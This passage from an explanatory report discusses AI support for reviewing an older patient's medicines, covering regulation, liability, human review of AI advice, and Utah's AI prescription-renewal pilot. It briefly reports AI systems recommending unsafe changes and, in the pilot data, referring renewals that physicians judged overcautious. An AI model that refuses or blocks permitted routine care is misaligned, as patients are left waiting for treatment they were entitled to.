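The RACGP advises changing medicines "generally one at a time, slowly over weeks or months". NPS MedicinesWise, an Australian organisation that publishes advice on medicines, gives the same rule. If Mrs Hall stopped four drugs on Monday and felt dizzy on Thursday, nobody would know which one to restart.

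The word "generally" allows exceptions, and she needs one. Ibuprofen and gliclazide could each put her in hospital this week, so she stops both today. The GP can still tell their effects apart, because stopping ibuprofen will affect her knees and ankles, while stopping gliclazide will affect her blood sugar. She stops amlodipine two weeks later. If she stopped it today too and her ankles improved, the GP would not know whether ibuprofen or amlodipine had caused the swelling.

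After that, people could reasonably disagree about the order. A cardiologist might want to start dapagliflozin next, since it could prevent an admission for heart failure. Mrs Hall would rather deal with the sleeping tablet, because she most fears another night on the floor. No trial has compared the two orders, and the difference in risk over a couple of months is probably small, so her preference should decide the order.

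Software can help by checking for interactions at every stage of the plan as well as in the final result. For example, five changes made on four dates produce four new combinations of medicines to check. The drawback of making changes gradually is that it takes more appointments. SPPiRE's reviews took 30 to 40 minutes each, and Muth and colleagues doubted that their method would fit into a ten-minute consultation, so they intended doctors to spread it over several.

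If the notes record several changes on the same date without reasons, the doctor probably worked straight through the list. The RACGP recommends making one change at a time and labels this recommendation consensus-based. This approach is sensible, but researchers have not shown that patients do better with it than with faster changes.

### Plan the tapering and the replacements

Stopping zopiclone is the right goal, but stopping it "tonight" is unsafe. Errors of this kind also appeared in the NHS evaluation. Mrs Hall knows what would happen, because she stopped it abruptly last year and hardly slept for three nights. The RACGP lists such bad experiences among the reasons patients refuse to try again, and it recommends a written tapering plan for drugs that need slow withdrawal.

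She takes 7.5 mg a night. The GP proposes reducing this every two weeks, to three-quarters of the dose, then half, then a quarter, then none, and letting her stay at any stage longer if she sleeps badly. A language model could turn this into a large-print calendar, but the pharmacist needs to check that the tablets can be divided into those doses and that she can divide them with stiff fingers.

She can stop ibuprofen without tapering, but she needs something else for her knee pain. If her knees hurt as much as before, she will buy another packet. She agrees to see a physiotherapist for exercises and a walking stick, and the GP offers a steroid injection if those don't help enough. On lunch club days she will take furosemide at two o'clock, when she gets home. This change was possible only because she had explained about the bus, and it may do as much as any of the others to prevent a fall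 at midnight.

She also asks whether the GP is giving up on her. According to the RACGP, some patients take an offer to stop a medicine as a sign that they are not worth treating. The GP explains that each change is meant to prevent a fall or a hospital admission. She is more likely to believe this from a doctor who has just offered her an injection and a possible new heart drug than from a leaflet.

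A plan to stop a drug is unfinished if it has no doses, dates or replacement. Evidence on stopping drugs is limited, but randomised trials indicate that frail older people can come off some blood pressure drugs, according to *Deprescribing antihypertensive drugs in frail older adults*. McCarthy and colleagues report that the mild withdrawal problems in SPPiRE included indigestion after stopping a drug like omeprazole and itching after stopping an antihistamine.

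### Agree who watches for what

The Scottish Government attributes 36% of the harm from medicines to the monitoring and reporting stage. NICE wants the plan to name the person who coordinates care and to include a review that may lead to restarting a drug. For Mrs Hall it could look like this, with thresholds that her GP might choose but that are not fixed rules:

| Change | Who watches, and for what | When to act |
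|---|---|---|
| Stop ibuprofen | Mrs Hall: whether she can manage the stairs. Nurse: kidney test at two weeks | Stairs too painful: offer the injection |
| Stop gliclazide | Mrs Hall: thirst and finger-prick readings. Nurse: blood test at three months | Readings often above 15 mmol/L: add a safer drug |
| Stop amlodipine | Nurse: blood pressure sitting and standing after two weeks | Upper figure stays above 150: restart at a low dose |
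| Taper zopiclone | Mrs Hall: a sleep diary. Pharmacist: a call every two weeks | Several bad nights in a row: stay at the same dose |
| Continue apixaban | Nurse: weight and kidney function every three months | Weight reaches 60 kg: lower the dose |

Software is well suited to most of the reminders. It can flag an overdue blood test, send a weekly question about dizziness and alert the practice to a worrying answer. A named person still has to receive the alert and act on it. Only Mrs Hall can report that she felt faint on Tuesday, and she needs to know whom to ring.

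She also needs to know what to do when she is ill. Vomiting or diarrhoea can dehydrate her, and some of her drugs, including ramipril, furosemide and metformin, could then harm her. The Scottish Government has updated its guidance on which medicines patients may need to pause during such illness. Her daughter, who visits twice a week, agrees to keep a copy on the fridge.

The GP also records why each medicine was stopped. In interviews with Spurway and colleagues, patients complained of fragmented records and a lack of continuity in their care. If the reason isn't written down, a hospital doctor could later restart amlodipine, or an AI system could flag it as missing, as happened with the heart medicines of the frail 80-year-old in the NHS evaluation.

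If a plan says only "monitor", without stating who will check, when, and what result would prompt action, nobody has agreed to do anything. The case for follow-up rests mainly on consensus, with some indirect support from SPPiRE, where restarting a drug usually resolved the problems caused by withdrawing it.

| Step | Software can | The clinician must | The patient must | Sign that it was skipped | Basis |
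|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check what she takes | Compare lists and dispensing records | Look in the bag, weigh her | Say what she buys, skips or delays | The list matches the screen exactly | Consensus; one part of a trial |
| Find each medicine's reason | Search letters, put prescriptions in date order | Examine her, answer for changing a colleague's prescription | Say what was happening when it began | "No indication, stop" or "on repeat, continue" | Consensus; a hint from one trial |
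| Establish goals and outlook | Suggest questions, estimate frailty | Judge her outlook and discuss it honestly | Say what she most wants and most fears | Only disease targets in the notes | Consensus; non-randomised studies |
| Rank the recommendations | Find high-risk drugs, redo the list with new facts | Weigh each option against her goals | Say which risks she would accept | The plan follows the system's order | Trial evidence for tackling high-risk drugs first; otherwise consensus |
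| Make one change at a time | Check each new combination | Decide what cannot wait | Choose the order when the choice is close | Several changes on one date, with no reason given | Consensus |
| Plan tapering and replacement | Draft a calendar | Set safe doses, offer an alternative | Say what she can manage and what failed before | "Stop" with no doses, dates or substitute | Trials for some drugs; otherwise consensus |
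| Agree on monitoring | Send reminders, flag missed tests | Respond to problems, record the reasons | Report symptoms, know whom to ring | "Monitor" with no name, date or threshold | Consensus; indirect trial support |

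## What do the law and professional rules require?

Most rules on AI treatment advice assume that a clinician will check each recommendation against what they know of the patient and reject the bad ones, roughly as Mrs Hall's GP did. In the United States, software that makes such a check possible can fall outside device regulation. In the European Union, makers of high-risk systems will have to design them to allow this check, but the rule does not yet apply to medical software.

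### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from that category, so developers can sell it without FDA clearance. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the law. The 6 January version replaced the 2022 guidance, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and the FDA issued a minor correction on 29 January.

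Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the text, lists four conditions. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
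4. It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software needs, how they built it, and how well it worked and in which patients. The output should also point out missing or unexpected facts about the patient. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, however good the explanation, because the doctor has no time to check the output. The FDA gives automation bias as one reason for excluding this software.

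Two of the FDA's examples show which software it regulates as a device. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not regulated as a device because the doctor can read the full studies and see which ones best match the patient. The depression program is a device because the doctor can do neither.

If Mrs Hall lived in America, a program that followed these recommendations should have alerted her doctor that her recorded weight was four years old. A reminder that the record omits medicines bought in shops might also have prompted someone to ask about ibuprofen.

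The January revision also relaxed enforcement of the third condition. Software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list still fails it, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that drafts a treatment plan for someone with cognitive impairment, accounting for other illnesses, age and preferences, for a professional to revise and finalise. But people may disagree about whether only one option is appropriate for an older patient. If a program had displayed only "stop apixaban" for Mrs Hall, that question would have been settled before her doctor saw the screen.

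The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends and provides, so a developer could meet it by linking to studies even if no doctor ever opens them. The condition is also hard to apply to language models, because a doctor can check whether a cited trial supports the answer but usually can't find out why the model cited that trial rather than one with a different result.

MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market yet makes regulated use of generative AI, which writes text or creates images. Doctors who ask language models about treatment are therefore using software that the FDA has not cleared for that purpose.

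### Software for patients, and what the FDA may do next

The exemption covers only software for professionals. A program that sends treatment recommendations to patients or carers is a device, even if it would be exempt if it sent the same list to a doctor. The distinction makes sense because patients usually have less knowledge to help them spot a mistake. In practice the FDA leaves many low-risk health apps alone. In October the FDA (2026) issued final guidance on apps that drug companies provide alongside prescription medicines, which can include symptom trackers and dose reminders, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps*.

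The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a discussion paper from August that rates each function by the harm a wrong output could do and how much the software does on its own. The second scale has four levels: giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. Functions for patients might need stricter controls, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

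Under this approach, developers would first test a system on standard cases and then confirm the results in clinical use, somewhat as a medical student passes exams before practising under supervision. They could, for example, run the system on real patients without anyone acting on its output. Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how developers should decide whether a system performs well enough. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

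The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only, so nothing in it is policy yet. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Human oversight in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires the hospital or practice to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

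When AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 usually requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. No similar rule applies to medicines.

These duties do not yet bind medical systems. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley reports, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

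| Type of high-risk system | Medical example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's own list | Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval | Most software sold to recommend treatments | 2 August 2028 |

Device makers had lobbied to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise kept both sets of rules. Only a narrow group of devices may fall outside the high-risk category, such as some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Until 2028, medical device law still applies, and it generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs treatment decisions.

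Whether EU law treats software as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states. A doctor who asks a general chatbot about apixaban may therefore be using a product that neither medical device law nor Article 14 of the AI Act covers.

### Decisions by software alone

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions in any field. AK Europa (2026) describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. The rule covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which would include stopping someone's anticoagulant. If the decision uses health data, the software's owner needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

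A clinician's approval normally takes a decision outside this rule, but a token approval may not. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score counted as an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it when refusing loans. A clinic whose doctors approve almost every AI proposal within seconds might face a similar argument. But a court could well treat doctors differently from lenders, because doctors examine the patient and have their own professional duties.

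The European Commission proposed loosening the ban in late 2025. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Britain relaxed its own version in 2025 but kept the restriction for decisions based on health data. Under British law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

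### Must the doctor tell the patient?

Informed consent law mostly concerns the treatment itself. In the 2015 Montgomery case, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must explain reasonable alternatives and any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. About half of American states have a similar test, and most of the others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. Neither test deals directly with how the doctor arrived at the advice. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that American consent law would generally not require doctors to disclose that they used AI.

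Some newer laws do require disclosure, but each has limits:

| Law | What it requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record must review what it produces and tell their patients they use it | No set level of detail |
| California, since January 2025 | Clinical messages written by generative AI must carry a notice and explain how to reach a person | No notice if a licensed professional has reviewed the message |
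| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | People must know when they are dealing directly with an AI system | Does not cover advice that a doctor passes on |
| EU data protection law | Patients must learn of solely automated decisions and the logic behind them | Does not cover advice that a doctor genuinely reviews |

California's exception is based on the assumption that review removes the risk, but many physicians in the study that Dullabh and colleagues describe sent faulty drafts unedited. Under California's rule, a patient could receive such a draft without notice because a doctor had looked at it.

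Opponents of disclosure usually argue that doctors already rely on textbooks, calculators and colleagues without announcing each one. A long consent form could also distract patients from more important facts, such as the chance of a stroke. Doctors may also have a self-interested reason not to disclose, since in a 2025 experiment by Reis and colleagues, American adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if an advertisement mentioned that they used AI.

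Clinicians should disclose their use of AI partly because patients care about it. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) mentions a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. Disclosure can also improve the decision. If Mrs Hall knows that the list came from her medical record alone, she has a reason to mention what the record leaves out. Her clinician could say, "The computer suggested stopping this, but it only has your prescriptions," which would take a few seconds and invite a correction. A waiting-room poster about the practice's use of AI would probably neither address patients' concerns nor improve the decision.

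### Who is liable?

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below a professional standard and caused harm. In England, doctors can usually defend themselves by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported their decision, provided that opinion is logical. Doctors are not automatically protected if they follow an AI system's recommendation, or automatically negligent if they reject it.

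Mrs Hall's case shows how this might work if things went badly:

| What the GP does | What happens to her | The GP's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice to stop apixaban | She has a stroke | Weak, because NICE advises against withholding an anticoagulant solely because of the risk of falls |
| Rejects that advice | She has a serious bleed | Strong, especially if the notes record her fear of a stroke |
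| Postpones dapagliflozin | She goes into hospital with heart failure | Defensible because of her low blood pressure, though the record contains a sound recommendation that the GP did not follow |

In 2019 Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in JAMA that American law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, because a doctor who follows unusual advice takes a legal risk even if the advice is better. For older people with several illnesses, standard care often comes from single-disease guidelines, so a doctor who reasonably departs from them may feel more legally exposed than one who follows them and adds another drug.

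Experiments with members of the public suggest how American jurors might react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) showed each of 2,000 adults one of four cases in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They were not similarly lenient toward doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care.

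Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan:

| Share who found the radiologist liable | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI system also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI system found it | 73% | 79% |

The share rose by about 14 to 17 percentage points when the radiologist had missed something the AI system found. If the system had made the same mistake, that gave the radiologist little or no protection. A radiologist who wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore have a reason to follow up every flag, including false ones. In the brain bleed case, fewer participants blamed the radiologist once they learned how often the system raised false alarms, which suggests that lawyers could reduce the effect by presenting that rate.

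Missing a bleed on a scan is different from deciding against a statin for a frail patient. The participants also read a short description rather than hearing a full trial, and in England a judge would normally decide the case. But a similar effect on treatment would be worrying, because a system that flags missing drugs leaves a written warning each time a doctor decides against one, and that warning would look right if the patient later had a heart attack. The doctor's best protection is to record the reason and what the patient wanted. If the software requires a reason only when the doctor rejects its advice, accepting the advice will always be quicker.

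Courts have given limited guidance. Mello and Guha (2024) found only about 50 American rulings on injuries involving software, most of which did not concern modern AI. In one 2022 ruling, a federal appeals court revived a claim against Cerner, a maker of electronic records software, over an ordering screen that allegedly delayed a patient's oxygen monitoring after surgery. Developers often use contracts to pass liability to hospitals.

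Several healthcare provider groups have told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is strong for hidden faults, such as a model that misreads combined prescriptions, but much weaker when the doctor could have discovered the problem by asking the patient.

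EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts will be able to presume a defect in some cases that are too technical for the patient to prove. The rules cover products sold from that date, and they do not remove the doctor's duty of care.

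### What professional bodies expect

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published a position paper on AI in September 2026. As epocrates summarises it, the paper has four positions:

- AI must support the relationship between patient and physician.
- Physicians must renew their skills in caring for people and learn new ones for using AI.
- AI must support independent clinical judgement without replacing it.
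- Physicians and health systems must find and reduce bias in algorithms.

The ACP recommends tailoring the explanation to the patient but "erring on the side of disclosure", according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). It does not expect doctors to describe every model in detail. It treats doctors' loss of skill as an ethical problem because patients suffer if the system errs and the doctor can no longer tell. The ACP says AI should rarely act autonomously, and only on simple, low-risk decisions with a clinician always available. A review of 12 medicines would be hard to fit into that category.

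The paper also warns employers against using the time AI saves to book more patients. This warning may matter as much as any of the four positions, since a thorough medication review takes time.

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society have listed "five enduring responsibilities for physicians". Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) reports that the AMA regards doctors' trust, judgement and ethical conduct as the foundation of care. The list comes with a plan for other professions, patients, policymakers and insurers.

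The AMA's recent policies are more specific. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AMA delegates voted in 2026 to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician and to have auditable evidence of safety. They also want insurers to disclose the clinical reasoning and the version of the tool when they use AI to refuse payment. Both organisations have an interest in keeping physicians in charge, so their policies are better evidence of what the profession will accept than of which arrangement is safest.

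State medical boards, unlike these two organisations, can discipline doctors. The boards' national federation advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its recommendations, and should be ready to justify their decision whether or not they follow a recommendation.

### Does requiring review produce real review?

A rule can require a doctor to approve each recommendation, but approval may take five minutes or five seconds. The system in the NHS evaluation would have produced about 4,600 flags in a practice with 10,000 ordinary patients. Reviewing them would take about 380 hours at five minutes each or about 26 hours at 20 seconds each, and the records would show a clinician's approval either way.

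Something like this seems to have happened in American health insurance, where many states require a doctor to review a refusal made on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. The doctors were refusing payment, not choosing treatments, but the case shows that a doctor can sign off on a decision with very little review.

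Clinicians miss many errors even when they do look, so lack of time is only part of the problem. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly could not do what the policies expected. Green argued that the requirement could make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to the person supervising it. Green proposed instead that the organisation be required to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

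The FDA's fourth condition requires only that a doctor be able to check the advice. Article 14 goes further by requiring that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but a regulator would still have to decide how many errors a reviewer may miss.

Hospitals could measure for themselves how well their doctors catch AI errors. Airports test security staff by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. A hospital could similarly add a few known errors to the AI recommendations its doctors review, and make sure that any error a doctor accepts is removed before it reaches a patient. The hospital would learn what share of these errors its doctors catch, and whether that share falls late in the day or when they have many recommendations to review. Some of the errors would need to be plausible, such as a recommendation to restart a statin that a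 frail patient had chosen to stop.

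## Could some treatment decisions be left to AI alone?

In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that for some tasks, having a doctor check AI advice may soon make care worse. This contradicts the usual assumption that a doctor's check makes the advice safer. They predict that AI alone will outperform doctors at the cognitive parts of medicine, whether or not the doctors use AI. The essay is partly a reply to Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class".

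### The case for leaving the doctor out

Emanuel and colleagues say that AI already rivals or beats physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, putting a person in charge of correcting it makes the results worse. They expect the gap to widen, because models keep improving while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. They think AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

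epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) give the main results the essay relies on:

| Task | AI alone | Physicians | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% (AMIE, a Google system) | 37% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Taking a medical history | 85% rated favourably (AMIE) | 50% | The same consultations |
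| Putting the right diagnosis first | 60% of 377 cases (OpenAI's o3) | 15.9% of 302 of those cases | Complex written cases |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 92% (GPT-4) | 76%, with GPT-4's help | Written cases based on real patients |
| Reaching the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days | Real patients with type 2 diabetes |

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

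### Adding a person to a better system

The claim about human correction rests largely on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination improved the result when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

People with AI still did better on average than people without it, so the finding counts against a doctor's involvement only where AI alone is available and better. The experiments also date from before mid-2023, and many used tasks with a single right answer, which makes them a poor match for deciding how many tablets an 80-year-old should take.

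The finding is plausible all the same, and a rough calculation shows why. The intensive care doctors whom Festor and colleagues tested would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Suppose they kept those rates whatever the quality of the system:

| Share of recommendations that are harmful | Harmful ones stopped, per 1,000 | Good ones stopped, per 1,000 | Review breaks even if a harmful one does |
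|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 249 | 203 | 0.8 times the damage of stopping a good one |
| 8% | 66 | 267 | 4 times the damage |
| 1% | 8 | 287 | 35 times the damage |

If every mistake mattered equally, a doctor's review would help only if the system was wrong more than about 26% of the time. As the system improves, doctors have fewer errors to catch and more chances to reject good recommendations. Doctors who had learned to trust the system would probably reject fewer good recommendations, but they might also miss more bad ones.

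Some mistakes do more harm than others, though, and most of the experiments measured accuracy, which counts them all equally. A tenfold overdose can easily do 35 times as much damage as a short delay while a doctor checks a sound prescription. Review can therefore lower a system's accuracy and still protect patients. It is hardest to justify where the system is rarely wrong and its errors are mild.

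### From simulated consultations to older patients

The most relevant figures here are the 90% against 37% for treatment, from a study that Tu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Actors played the patients, and both AMIE and 20 primary care physicians talked to them by typing, which is normal for a language model but not for most doctors. The physicians could not examine anyone or look through a bag of medicines. Some of the gap probably reflects the typing, but it is too wide for explanations like this to account for all of it.

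The standard of success is a bigger problem. Emanuel and colleagues claim that AI is good at prescribing "guideline-concordant" treatment, which is usually right for a 45-year-old with one disease. But checking agreement with guidelines can't detect mistakes like the plan that gave Boyd and colleagues' 79-year-old woman 12 medicines, or the advice in the NHS evaluation to restart a frail 80-year-old's heart drugs, because both followed guidelines.

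The comparison between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it also differs for treatment. The scores in the table, 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for doctors using it, are for diagnosis. When Goh and colleagues tested decisions about what to do next, GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. They reply that the models in these studies are out of date, and that researchers often tested them without any setup for the task. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates points out that some of their own best results come from GPT-4 and o3, which have also been superseded. Relying on those results is less inconsistent than it looks, because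 a newer model would probably also beat doctors where an old one did, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer models. Newer models have very likely widened the gap on written cases, but written cases still differ from real patients, who may forget to mention a drug they take, such as ibuprofen.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that the essay equates better task performance with better care. Hospitals have spent decades improving quality measures that turned out to have little effect on patients. Ranji also cites the Kenyan trial, in which treatment plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

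The insulin study is the strongest item in the table because it involved real patients and measured a result that matters to them, though it had only 32 participants. A voice assistant asked each patient for blood sugar readings and adjusted one drug by a fixed protocol. This task is much narrower than reviewing 12 medicines, but it is a good candidate for AI to handle alone.

Two of the essay's four authors would profit from autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Doctors have an opposing interest. In a survey by Sermo, a physician network, no respondent wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

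### Does it help to have someone who must answer for the decision?

In October, two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, accepted in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argued that choosing a treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, as UVA Research News reports in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Real patients often differ from those in trials, or want something the trials did not measure, so a doctor may be right to depart from the textbook answer. Someone then has to answer for that decision, and Parsons and Rodman see this accountability, "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty", as the clinician's lasting role.

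A good deal of evidence supports their point about patients' risks and goals. They also claim that a clinician who must answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". That is probably true, but the clinician's decision may not be better, since the motive could be to protect the patient or to avoid a lawsuit.

Research on accountability partly supports their claim. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task with a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice. Students who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the wider research found that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know in advance that they must explain how they decided to someone whose opinion they can't guess. People who have already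 committed to a choice tend to put their effort into defending it.

Legal liability has a weaker record. In a 2020 JAMA review of 37 studies, Mello and colleagues found that greater malpractice risk was generally not associated with better care. Liability may also push doctors towards the wrong decision. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The doctor can accept the flag, which could lead to a needless biopsy, or reject it, which requires a written justification and leaves the doctor legally exposed if the tool turns out to be right. They argue that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without reliably protecting patients.

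Accountability therefore seems most useful when a doctor has to explain a decision, ideally to the patient. Having someone to blame afterwards may matter for justice and compensation, but it does little to show that the decision will be better.

An institution could take over part of this role. A company or hospital can pay compensation, look for patterns across thousands of patients, withdraw a faulty version and correct the fault for everyone. Individual doctors see too few strokes among their own patients to learn much from them. But an institution takes on these duties only if someone requires it to. Doctronic, the first company in Utah's programme, stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)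 proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

Utah now requires companies to insure themselves against harm from AI decisions, and every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician. If that physician never looks at the case, the patient can sue them, but they have not thought about the decision. Parsons and Rodman would not count that as accountability, since they say ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision". An institution also can't tell Mrs Hall's GP how she weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. Someone has to ask her, and before the system can do so instead, researchers must show that her answer changes what it does.

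### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilots are an early test of how far a state can reduce physicians' involvement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves who they are and photographs the medicine's label or bottle.
2. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database.
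3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

The system cannot start a medicine or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and the system must hand over cases that are complicated or contain conflicting information.

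The list of about 190 medicines leaves out controlled drugs and injections, but it is still broader than "routine renewals" suggests. It includes apixaban and clopidogrel, which can cause serious bleeding, and diphenhydramine and glimepiride, which are on the Beers list. It also includes ibuprofen and nine of Mrs Hall's eleven prescriptions.

Physicians' involvement was to fall in three stages:

| Phase | Patients | What a physician does | Type of oversight |
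|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Clinician review |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Checks every renewal after the system has issued it | Autonomous action |
| Three | Everyone after that | Checks 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Autonomous action |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before it can move to phase two. This is an improvement, because the state would have learned very little about anticoagulants from 250 renewals that were mostly for statins. The state also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the sedative butalbital.

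### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from phase one as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second thought the renewal appropriate | 43 |
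| Neither physician thought it appropriate | 22 |
| The system passed the request to a physician | 280 |
| The physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

The second physician considered about two-thirds of the first physician's queries unnecessary, which someone who agrees with Emanuel and colleagues could take as evidence that review mostly caused delay. But the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. Nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first physician accepted.

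The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the system had collected. If it failed to ask about falls, the physicians would not know about them. This can matter a lot, since reviewers in the Nigerian study who read only the notes were far more impressed than physicians who had examined the patients. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, which could help if the evaluators speak to patients or obtain their full records.

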